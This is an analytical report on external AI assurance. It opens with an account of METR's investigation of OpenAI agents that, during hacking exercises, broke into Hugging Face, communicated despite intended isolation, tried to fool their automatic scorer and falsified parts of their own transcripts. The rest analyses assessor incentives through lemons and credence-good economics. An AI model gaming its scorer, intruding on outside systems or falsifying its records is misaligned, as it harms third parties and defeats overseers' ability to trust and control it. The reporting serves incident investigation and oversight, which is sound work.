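In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI did not have to report the breach under this law, because it defines such incidents narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI still invited METR to investigate.

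METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its own terms more fully than most outside assessments do. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with the company on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the exercise contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement did not cover whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went.

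About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators could not query it, so they could not test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

The investigators still learned a great deal. Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate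 the secret codes that counted as answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code, which OpenAI had never set it to do.

How much METR could conclude depended on which records OpenAI supplied, and that changed over three visits.

| Visit in 2026 | Agent transcripts available | Estimated share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown |
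| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and got the figure of about 30%. With the final set, METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to an agent.

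The missing records mattered. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands that had not run as shown. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, and said it was willing to go ahead without them if its report could state the gap. OpenAI agreed, saying that gathering everything would take substantially more time. After METR's second draft warned that it might be missing important events, OpenAI collected a nearly complete set and invited the team back. The prospect of METR publicly reporting that it had seen only a minority of the activity may have given OpenAI a reason to share more, as Grossman and Milgrom would have expected, though OpenAI may also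 simply have needed the extra days.

The extra data also made the three investigators rely heavily on AI assistants, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The assistants were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR acknowledged that it would not necessarily have noticed if the assistants had lied.

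OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It let METR publish thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained the main model. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

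Readers on the forum LessWrong, where METR also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, disagreed about how useful this was. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could edit it, cut off future access and still take credit for openness. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, required by law if necessary. Another conceded the limits but thought the result was much better than having only the company's own version. The finding about falsified transcripts is evidence that OpenAI did not restrict the work to harmless topics, but it gives no reassurance about the questions OpenAI excluded. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* fills some of the gaps with the company's own investigation, but METR did not see that report before publication or check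 its claims.

METR wants a more regular process in which companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Government officials may get much stronger rights. Draft EU rules from April 2026 specify that the European Commission's access can extend to model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer gives its employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation. The explicit mention of weights matters because a right to the same access as employees would not have let METR query the main model, which OpenAI had locked its own researchers out of.

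### Sharing without handing over

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip. It encrypts its data so that even the machine's owner cannot read them, and it produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running. The developer puts in its model and the assessor puts in its test questions. Both use the fingerprint to check that the chip is running the program they agreed on, and only the agreed result, such as a score, comes out. This keeps the model's weights hidden from the assessor and the questions hidden from the developer, which could otherwise use them for training.

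OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the British government's AI institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. The trial showed that the approach can work, but a frontier model runs on many chips at once, which makes it much harder to run in an enclave. An enclave also proves only which program ran on which file. The developer could submit a different model from the one it sells, unless the assessor can compare the model's fingerprint with that of the live system, and the assessor can't examine a risky internal tool that nobody mentions.

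Having to agree on a program beforehand seriously limits investigations. METR added its search for falsified transcripts during the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them and follow-up work had found examples. A program fixed on the first day would probably not have included that search.

On-site review is more flexible. The assessor works in the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement and takes away only what the developer has cleared. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the assessment team, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may read. Hurel and colleagues propose familiar security rules: giving each person only the access the task requires, setting an end date, and planning as if someone will eventually break in.

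METR's visits included two examples of checking without full disclosure. OpenAI gave it the 1.2 million entries that looked like messages between agents, but not the 18.8 million others in the same store. An OpenAI researcher examined the others together with METR, and they did not look like deliberate communication. The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so METR estimated them all. It tested its method by asking OpenAI for the true times of only twenty actions, and its estimates were within a few minutes.

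Neither check would necessarily catch a developer determined to deceive. METR relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction. Tracing messages was a stronger safeguard, because a missing transcript would leave messages without an author. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, and a company that removed both an agent's transcript and its messages would have left no such gap.

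A safe harbour helps a different group, the researchers who test public products without an invitation. It is a promise, by the company or in law, not to punish them for research in good faith. Adan and colleagues note that these researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for such protection, and Brundage and colleagues would make it conditional on following established best practices, so that it does not excuse real harm. The benefit is plausible, but supporters rely more on researchers' accounts of the risks they face than on any count of the extra faults they would report. A safe harbour also doesn't give researchers access to any new records, so they still see only what the public product shows.

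### Making the gaps visible

If a developer will not share something, the assessor can at least report its absence. AEF-1, the standard that members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote for their own work in 2025, covers both this reporting and the minimum access an assessor needs. SecureBio, for example, says that in applying the standard it discloses which versions of a model it tested, how long it had them, and whether the developer paid. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so publicly. It also asks for versions without safety filters, so readers can find out whether the developer supplied one.

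SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication, but developers may flag only confidential business information for removal. OpenAI had a much broader right to redact anything non-public from METR's report, but METR's statement about how important the redactions were gave readers much of the assurance that a stricter contract would have given.

Statements like these make it harder for readers to mistake a missing test for a passed one, a mistake that lets firms that withhold information escape suspicion. But they bind only the assessors who adopt them. A developer that dislikes the terms can turn the assessor away, and no report will record the refusal.

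## Why buyers pay little for rigorous assessment

Even an assessor with full access needs someone to pay for a thorough assessment, and companies may decline to for two reasons. Some want rigour, meaning a high chance of finding any serious fault, but can't tell which assessors offer it. Others can tell, but buy a cheaper assessment because they need only the certificate. The two problems are easy to confuse because both leave shallow assessors with most of the business, but better information about assessors helps only the companies that want rigour.

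### The market for lemons

The classic account of hidden quality is Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which is about used cars. An owner knows whether a car is any good but a buyer does not, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") have to sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this price too low and keep their cars. That lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and the price falls further.

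In Akerlof's numerical example, cars range in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so a sale at any price between the two values would leave both better off. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers value a typical one at 0.75, which is less than the price. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody sells a car.

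An honest expert who inspects the cars could fix this market, and AI assurance is supposed to play the same role for AI systems. But Akerlof, writing about schools that grade their pupils, noted that a certifier must itself be credible. If customers can't judge assessors either, the market for inspections can fail in the same way as the car market.

### A worked example

Suppose that one AI system in twenty has a serious fault that would cost the company using it £4 million. The company can hire a rigorous assessor, who finds 75% of such faults, or a cursory one, who finds 15%. Fixing a fault once it is found costs nothing. A rigorous assessment is worth 1/20 × 75% × £4 million, or £150,000. All amounts below are in thousands of pounds.

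| | Rigorous assessment | Cursory assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the customer | 150 | 30 |
| Cost to the assessor | 100 | 20 |
| Net gain | 50 | 10 |

If a share q of assessors are rigorous and customers can't tell which, the most a customer will pay is

150q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 120q.

A rigorous firm needs at least 100 per job to cover its costs, so it survives only if q is at least 70/120, or about 0.58. Suppose q is 0.6 and customers pay 102. A rigorous firm then earns 2 per job and a cursory firm earns 82. The cursory firm earns 80 more at any common price, which gives existing firms a reason to cut corners and new firms a reason to start out cursory. Once q drops below 0.58, rigorous firms lose money on every job and leave. Customers then pay at most 30 for assessments that yield a net gain of 10 instead of 50. This loss of 40 per assessment occurs because nobody does the thorough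 work, not because customers are overpaying.

A high price doesn't prove that an assessor is thorough. Rigorous firms can't afford to charge less than 100, so any firm that did would reveal itself as cursory. While rigorous firms remain, cursory ones therefore do best by matching their price.

The threshold of 0.58 depends on the values assumed. If a rigorous assessment were worth 200, rigorous firms would need a share of only 0.41 to survive, but if it were worth 120, they would need 0.78. The market is most fragile when a rigorous assessment is worth only slightly more than it costs.

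A rigorous firm could charge more if it proved its quality. If competition has pushed the price of a cursory assessment down to 20, a customer gains 10 by buying one, and would therefore pay up to 140 for an assessment it knew to be rigorous. The rigorous firm can then spend up to 40 per job on proof, such as accreditation or tests of whether it can find planted faults. If proof costs more than that, the market will continue to supply only cursory assessments.

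### Why experience teaches customers so little

A buyer can judge a bottle of wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence good for things that are harder to judge. Economists have since used the term for two kinds of purchase. In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can see afterwards whether it worked, as when a motorist has a car repaired. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as when a shopper can't taste whether food sold as organic was grown with pesticides. AI assessment is often like the second kind, because the customer may never learn whether there was a fault to find.

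In the worked example, 95% of systems have no serious fault. Rigorous and cursory assessors both return clean reports on these systems, and nothing goes wrong later, so the customer can't tell which kind it hired. A company with a single system will probably never find out. A bank that commissions 100 assessments has a better chance, because about five of its systems will be faulty. A rigorous assessor will find roughly four of the faults, while a cursory one will probably find one at most. But even the bank can tell the difference only if the missed faults come to light and it can be sure they existed on the day of the test.

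*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit a customer's ignorance. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment means doing more than the problem requires, and overcharging means billing for work the expert did not do. An assessor who runs a standard set of questions and bills for a long investigation may be both undertreating and overcharging. An assessor who sells a full audit of a recipe chatbot is overtreating.

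In their model, experts deal honestly if customers are alike, stay with the expert who diagnosed the problem, and are protected by verifiability, liability or both. Verifiability means the customer can check what work the expert did, as when a mechanic hands over the old part. Liability means the expert must do enough to solve the problem. With neither protection, experts always do the cheap job. Customers expect this, so they buy only if the cheap job is worth its price.

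An AI assessor can make its work partly verifiable by handing over a log of every test it ran. Liability is harder to arrange. Dulleck and Kerschbamer noted that a badly repaired machine may work for a while and may then break down for reasons unrelated to the repair, including the owner's carelessness. AI assessors can deny blame even more easily, since developers often change models and filters after a test.

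### What happened when people played the game

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory on 936 people, who traded as sellers and customers over 16 rounds. Some customers needed an expensive service and others a cheap one, and only the seller learned which. The researchers switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation (whether customers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before) on and off in every combination. In the table of selected results, undertreatment is the share of customers needing the expensive service who got the cheap one, and the last column is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

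| Conditions | Customers who traded | Undertreatment | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation only | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition only | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability only | 82% | Ruled out | 84% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | Ruled out | 81% |

Liability had by far the largest effect in the table. Competition brought in more customers and lowered the average price they paid by about a quarter, but it did not make sellers more honest. Undertreatment rose under competition, but the rise was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that competition increased undertreatment.

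Verifiability failed in the experiment because sellers rarely set prices that gave them the same profit on both services. In theory they will set such prices, which removes their motive to recommend the wrong service. For example, an assessor could charge 110 for a rigorous assessment and 30 for a cursory one, and make a profit of 10 on either. Sellers set prices like these only about 4% of the time, and nearly all the other prices made the cheaper service more profitable. A log of tests might therefore do little for AI customers unless they also know which tests they needed.

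Some sellers behaved better than the theory predicted, and 27% provided the right service in every round even without any protection. The experiment also limited the effect of reputation, because customers could not share information and knew only how a seller had treated them. However, they found out immediately when a service had failed, whereas customers of AI assessors usually don't.

### When the certificate is all the buyer wants

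Now suppose customers can recognise rigour perfectly. A company selling face-matching software wants to bid for a police contract that would earn it a profit of 200 before the cost of an assessment. The police ask for an independent assessment in the tender but don't specify how thorough it should be. As before, a rigorous assessment costs 100 and prevents harm worth 150, while a cursory one costs 20 and prevents harm worth 30. This time, however, the harm falls on passers-by whom the software wrongly matches to a watchlist.

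The company keeps 100 of its profit with a rigorous assessment and 180 with a cursory one, so it chooses the cursory one. Society loses 40, the difference between the net gain from a rigorous assessment and the net gain from a cursory one. The loss is the same as in the market for lemons, but here the company knows exactly what it is buying.

A perfect public rating of assessors would not help here, because the company would use it to find the cheapest acceptable certificate. It could even do harm, because without one, some companies that want only a certificate may hire a rigorous firm by accident, and a rating would let them avoid doing so. Telling the police which assessors are rigorous would help if the police cared enough about false matches to reject a weak certificate. If they also want only a document for the file, passers-by will be no safer, even though everyone involved in the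 sale is well informed.

Rigour costs an extra 80 and prevents an extra 120 of harm, so the company will choose it once it bears at least two-thirds of the harm. But it then has to find a rigorous assessor, and if it cannot recognise one, it is back in the market for lemons. A sector can easily have both problems, and solving one may only reveal the other.

Rules that require an assessment can add to the demand from buyers who only want a certificate. New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software, for example, guarantees business for auditors, but companies have a reason to pay for more than the legal minimum only if they gain from it. Online privacy seals are an older example of a certificate that was worth having even though websites could earn it through weak checks.

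### Evidence on demand

DSIT's 2024 survey of British business leaders found that nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%), and only 37% knew of model cards, short documents describing a model's performance and limits. Only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Red teaming is one of the better ways to find faults nobody has thought of, so many potential customers had not heard of a kind of test they might need. Awareness may have risen since.

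Only 44% of those surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing British regulations. This suggests that many companies could use help, but it gives little indication of how much they would pay for it, or whether they would want a thorough check or just a reassuring document.

DSIT's economic analysis suggests that most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation. That motive could lead them to want rigour if they expect hidden faults to come out eventually, or to want a certificate they can point to after something goes wrong. Consumers also put little pressure on businesses to choose assurance well. DSIT found that the public worried about a limited range of risks, so their purchases don't clearly show companies which other risks to reduce.

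Partnership on AI, a group of companies, researchers and civil society organisations, concludes in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (2026) that demand for independent assurance does not reflect its value. It attributes demand to regulation, liability and market expectations. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, gives Partnership on AI's four reasons why demand has stalled: unclear regulatory expectations, little awareness of what assessors can offer, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks of new systems. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, adds a fifth reason from Partnership on AI's report, that developers already have their own testers. Wahl works for Armilla, which insures AI systems and stands to gain from more assurance.

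Most of these reasons fit neither the market for lemons nor certificate-only demand. A company that doesn't know its system is risky won't look for an assessor of any quality. One waiting for clearer rules may be acting sensibly, and one with good in-house testers may need less outside help. Partnership on AI comes closest to describing the lemons problem when it says that demand will grow as assessors improve, and that customers need better grounds for trusting them.

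Pratt also reports on a workshop that Partnership on AI co-hosted in Glasgow in March 2026, where 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. Of the 76 who answered a question about remedies, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, through public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. But these answers may be biased, because many of the people who attend a workshop on AI assurance sell it or study it, and sellers have a commercial interest in raising demand. Assurance providers have the same interest, and they told the DRCF that many firms may not realise how important outside validation is.

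In Glasgow, assessors said that they do most of their work before a system goes into use, and that customers request monitoring afterwards less than any other service. This fits certificate-only demand, since a company that needs a certificate to close a sale can stop once it has one. If it wanted to avoid harm, it would have good reason to keep checking, because both the system and its uses change. However, customers may also be monitoring their systems themselves or may not know that they can buy the service.

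British defence and security buyers are different, because a faulty system could lose them a battle or an agent. Imperial College London found that they want assurance partly to gain an operational advantage and partly to check suppliers' claims. Tight budgets, slow procurement, cultural barriers, limits on sharing information and confusion about what assessors offer hold back their demand. The confusion looks like a genuine lemons problem, since these buyers have strong reasons to want a system that works.

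### A weak statistic about quality

If cursory work were common, re-examining what assessors sell should reveal it. For this purpose, DSIT uses a finding from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the World Privacy Forum, that 38% of the tools reviewed featured at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be problematic. One concern was that people were using measures of fairness or explainability in settings where those measures were unsuitable.

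The 38% figure is weaker evidence about the assurance market than it appears. According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, the review covered 18 tools, so 38% is seven tools. Governments and international organisations used or published these tools, which ranged from questionnaires to software. They were not a sample of the services private assessors sell. A tool counted towards the 38% even if it only mentioned one of the measures. The review took place in 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed.

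Official endorsement appears to be a poor guide to quality. Kaye and Dixon found at least 12 items featuring the problematic measures in a catalogue published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. A customer who can't judge a method might reasonably check whether such a catalogue lists it, and would sometimes choose badly as a result.

Sellers can also exploit measures that are correct but incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* describes an experimental market for AI systems in which quality has two dimensions, one of them accuracy. Some of the lemons are as accurate as the good systems but worse on the other dimension, so their sellers gain by voluntarily disclosing the accuracy score. An assessor could similarly advertise that its test has thousands of questions, even if the questions are poor.

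### Missing prices

None of this evidence shows what customers actually pay for rigour. DSIT estimates the size of the whole market but gives no price for a single assessment. Brundage and colleagues give only rough estimates of what audits of frontier developers might cost. Their figures suggest that a longer audit with deeper access would command a higher price, whereas all cars sell at a single price in Akerlof's model. Customers can see how long assessors stay and what access they get, but neither guarantees that the assessors look in the right place.

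Publishing purchase terms would also help by showing whether large customers ask for a certificate or for a particular depth of testing. DSIT said in 2024 that it wanted to build its AI Management Essentials tool, a self-assessment based on existing standards, into government procurement. The tool could encourage better habits among suppliers, but a supplier's answers about its own management can't replace an outsider's test of its product. Wahl describes procurement rules as an underused way to create demand and says that Partnership on AI wants governments to update them now and eventually make independent assurance a condition of eligibility.

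### Why customers may reward rigour after all

Some researchers expect the market to do better than the lemons model predicts. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit credentials can set developers apart when they sell to governments and regulated industries, and that outside audits would save each customer from evaluating a frontier model itself. They argue that audits would become a normal cost of entering the market as more developers took part. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, standards or training, who thought regulation and market forces were both likely to push the field towards professional standards. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* summarises that research's commercial case for assurance, which is that it can prevent damage to a company's reputation, increase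 customers' trust and reassure investors.

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express part of this case as a formula for what an AI investment is worth to a company that dislikes risk:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is how strongly the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a company with a λ of 0.5 has a project with an expected return of 1,000 and a σ of 300. The project's risk-adjusted value is 850. If an audit cuts σ to 100, the value rises to 950, so the company should be willing to pay up to 100 for the audit even if the expected return stays the same.

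This works only if the company believes the audit, which brings back the problem of hidden quality. As Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, the formula also counts only the company's own returns unless someone explicitly adds the harm to outsiders. It therefore gives a bank a good reason to check a model that could lose the bank's money, but gives a software company little reason to protect outsiders.

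Some AI suppliers have reportedly offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales, which is evidence that business customers care about AI risk. An indemnity moves losses from the customer to the supplier, giving the supplier a stronger reason to find faults. It may also reduce visible demand for assurance, because a customer with an indemnity has less need to commission a check.

Groves and colleagues recommend that, where regulation is weak, training and standards should show how assurance supports business aims such as revenue as well as accountability. But a company persuaded mainly by revenue will want whatever kind of assurance brings in sales, which will be rigorous only if its customers insist on rigor.

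### The case that low demand is efficient

Perhaps customers pay little for rigour because it is worth little to anyone. In the worked example, a cursory assessment yields a net gain of 10 and a rigorous one costs 100, so the rigorous one is the better choice only if it is worth more than 110. If serious faults occurred in one system in forty instead of one in twenty, the rigorous assessment would be worth 75 and the cursory one 15. Both would then cost more than they were worth, and it would be best to do neither.

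Many real cases are probably like this. Plenty of AI systems do minor tasks, and members of the public in DSIT's focus groups saw no need for detailed information about assurance in low-risk uses. A developer's own testers may already have found most of the serious faults. An outside assessor with poor access may miss the rest, and a report soon goes out of date if the system keeps changing. Some assessments raise false alarms that take staff time to investigate. A company that knows all this can reasonably decline to buy an audit.

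The argument is much weaker where outsiders bear the harm, because the amount a company will pay for a check is then a very poor measure of its value to society. The argument also depends on companies knowing their risks, which DSIT's findings give reason to doubt. Market failure can also be part of why assessments have low value. If an assessment finds little because the developer withheld access, its low price is not evidence that one with adequate access would be worthless.

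### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations are consistent with low prices and shallow assessments, so asking people in the trade whether demand is too low won't distinguish between them. They do make different predictions about what would happen if conditions changed.

| Cause of low demand | Effect of reliable ratings of assessors | Effect of making companies bear more of the harm | Result of re-testing systems with clean reports |
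|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can't recognise rigour | Rigorous firms win work at higher prices | Little, without ratings | Many serious faults that customers would have paid to find |
| Customers want only a certificate | Little, or a shift to the cheapest certificate | More demand for rigour | Many serious faults that mostly harm outsiders |
| Rigour is worth less than it costs | Little | Little | Few serious faults that a better assessment would have found at reasonable cost |

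Ratings are the easiest of these to test. Researchers already plant hidden faults in AI models to study how well different tools find them, and they could give the same models to commercial assessors. They could then show each assessor's score to a random half of a group of companies about to buy an assessment, and see whether that half chose better assessors and paid more.

Re-testing would be more expensive. It would require a team with deep access, a random sample of systems that have already passed an assessment, and an estimate of how much harm each missed fault would have done, and to whom. Invoices and tender documents would be cheaper to collect. If they show that companies pay more for assessors who find more faults in systems that could lose them money, but choose the lowest bidder for systems that could harm only other people, then the main problem is that companies want only the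 certificate.

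## What happens when the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor

Under the auditee-pays model, the company being assessed chooses the assessor, negotiates the terms and pays the bill, even if it only wants a certificate. The assessor may then be lenient to keep the client, the company may try several assessors and publish the best result, or the two may agree on a scope that leaves out the worst problems. Any of these can happen even when the assessor is competent.

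Companies still choose and pay their own assessors for good practical reasons. A company knows when it needs an assessment, holds the records and can make its staff available. If customers had to pay instead, each would have a reason to wait for another to pay, because one report can serve them all. If taxpayers paid, they would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world.

### Fear of losing the client

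An assessor who finds a serious fault can report it and risk losing the client, or play it down and risk exposure. In money terms, leniency pays when

F > q × L.

Here F is the value of the fees at stake, q is the chance that somebody exposes the leniency, and L is what the assessor would then lose from the damage to its reputation. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 a year and would renew for five years, but will certainly leave after a harsh report. F is then $2.5 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, only a reputational loss of more than $25 million will keep a purely selfish assessor honest. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by only 20 percentage points, F falls to $500,000 and the threshold falls to $5 million. Strictly, F should count profit rather than fees, since an assessor that loses a client also saves the cost of the work.

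An assessor can't lose more business than it has. If it has n clients of equal size and exposure would drive them all away, L equals n × F, and leniency pays whenever q is below 1/n. A firm with 100 clients therefore has a reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is above 1%, while a firm with six clients needs that chance to be above about 17%. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, used similar reasoning to argue that large accounting firms should be more honest, because they put more business at risk by favouring any one client. This is a problem in frontier AI, where assessors have only a handful of developers to work for. An assessor that also has many customers in banking or medicine would have more to lose.

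Assessors may be lenient without intending to be, although the formula treats leniency as a deliberate calculation. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued that most bias in auditing is unconscious, because people who have a reason to reach a conclusion find the evidence for it more convincing. If they are right, the threat of punishment will reduce leniency less than the formula implies, since few auditors believe they are doing anything wrong.

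Unpaid assessors can also have a conflict of interest. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its fear of discouraging future invitations affected some judgement calls in its Hugging Face report.

### Shopping for a favourable opinion

A company can also get a lenient verdict from assessors who are all honest, if they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each assessor wrongly passes a faulty system with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k assessors passes it is

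1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 0.2 and three attempts, this is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The table also shows how shopping affects the value of a pass, assuming that one system in five is faulty, that sound systems always pass, and that readers see only the favourable report.

| Assessors tried | Chance that a faulty system gets a pass | Share of passed systems that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
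| 3 | 49% | 11% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |

As the number of attempts grows, the last column approaches 20%, the share of faulty systems before any testing. The certificate then gives no information about whether a system is faulty, even though no assessor has lied or lowered its standards. Three attempts would cost a leading developer only $0.9 million to $1.8 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for a fairly light audit.

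In practice, assessors' mistakes are correlated. If they all run the same public tests, they will tend to miss the same faults, and a second or third attempt will add little. But a company can also shop for a favorable assessor without paying for several audits, which leaves no failed audit to disclose. It can ask each candidate how it would approach the job and hire the one with the most convenient answer, or pick the firm with the highest pass rate.

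Opinion shopping is hard to detect in data because companies that change financial auditors after an unfavourable opinion often get another one, even if switching improved their chances. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, Lennox (2000) therefore compared the opinions British companies received with estimates of those they would have received had they made the opposite choice about switching auditors. Lennox found that the opposite choice would have led to unfavourable opinions more often. This is fairly good evidence that opinion shopping works, though it depends on a statistical model to estimate the opinions companies would have received.

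### Agreeing on a narrow scope

The easiest way for a company to get a clean report may be to define the assessor's job narrowly. The rigorous assessor from the earlier example finds 75% of serious faults. If the contract covers only a fifth of the places where a fault might be, and faults are equally likely everywhere, that assessor will find only 15% of them, the same share as the cursory assessor. The company can still put a respected name on the report.

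The real figure could be lower, because faults are more likely in some places than others and the company often knows where they are. A developer worried about an internal research model can commission an audit of its public chatbot instead. It can also schedule the audit before it connects a risky tool to the system.

A narrow scope often has a legitimate reason. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic program works on its own patients does not need a study of the developer's security, and no assessor can test everything. A narrow scope is also the only one of the three problems that a careful reader can see in the report itself, provided the report states its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, rather than only validate the approach the company selected, and to be able to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected.

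### What the theory of certifiers predicts

Economists modelled certifiers long before anyone audited AI, and they disagree about whether competition makes certifiers better or worse. They disagree mostly because they build their models on different assumptions about the certifier and the people who read its verdicts.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) assumes a certifier that can measure quality perfectly, announces beforehand what it will disclose, and keeps its word. Sellers know their own quality and decide whether to pay for certification. Buyers understand all this and draw the right conclusions. Even so, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing very little.

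The earlier disclosure example, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, shows why. If the certifier publishes every product's exact quality for a fee of c, the fee works like the cost of disclosure, so only firms with quality above 2c pay it. The most profitable fee is 25, which half the firms pay, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per firm in the market. The certifier could instead certify every firm that pays and reveal nothing else. If buyers then assume that an uncertified product is worth 0 and a certified one is worth the average of 50, every firm will pay a fee of just under 50, and the certifier will earn about four times as much as it would by publishing exact quality.

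In this example, the missing information does not harm trade, because every product is worth something to its buyer. When some products are worth less than nothing to buyers, Lizzeri's certifier has a reason to screen them out, and it reveals only whether a product meets this minimum standard, much like a pass-or-fail certificate. But the standard depends on what buyers lose, so such a certifier would have no reason to fail face-matching software that works well for the police but badly for passers-by. Competition can help in Lizzeri's model, since rival certifiers may reveal everything.

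*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009), a paper on bond-rating agencies, reached the opposite conclusion about competition. The agencies in its model are also honest, but their ratings contain random errors. A bond's issuer can look at several ratings and publish only the most favourable, and investors don't allow for the ones they never see.

How much the published ratings mislead depends on how hard the bond is to rate. Suppose a product deserves a score of 60 and three assessors each make errors that follow a bell curve. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the three scores will average just under 61. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it will average more than 68. Shopping for ratings therefore inflates scores only slightly for simple products, but it can inflate them badly for complex ones even when the assessors are honest.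 More agencies make the inflation worse because the issuer has more ratings to choose from. If investors commission the ratings instead, the bias shrinks, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for ratings could then collapse because investors who don't pay can benefit from what others have learned.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) also allows for rating agencies that lie. An agency earns its fee only if the issuer likes the rating enough to buy it, but it loses reputation if investors later catch it inflating. Agencies inflate more when many investors take ratings at face value and when the agencies expect to lose little reputation, as in a boom, when few bonds fail. Competition can again reduce efficiency by making it easier for issuers to shop for a favorable rating.

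| Model | The certifier | The readers | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizzeri | Accurate, and keeps to its announced rule | Draw correct conclusions | Can lead to full disclosure |
| Skreta and Veldkamp | Honest but imprecise | Ignore unpublished ratings | More inflation |
| Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro | Willing to lie if it pays | Some take ratings at face value | Can reduce efficiency |

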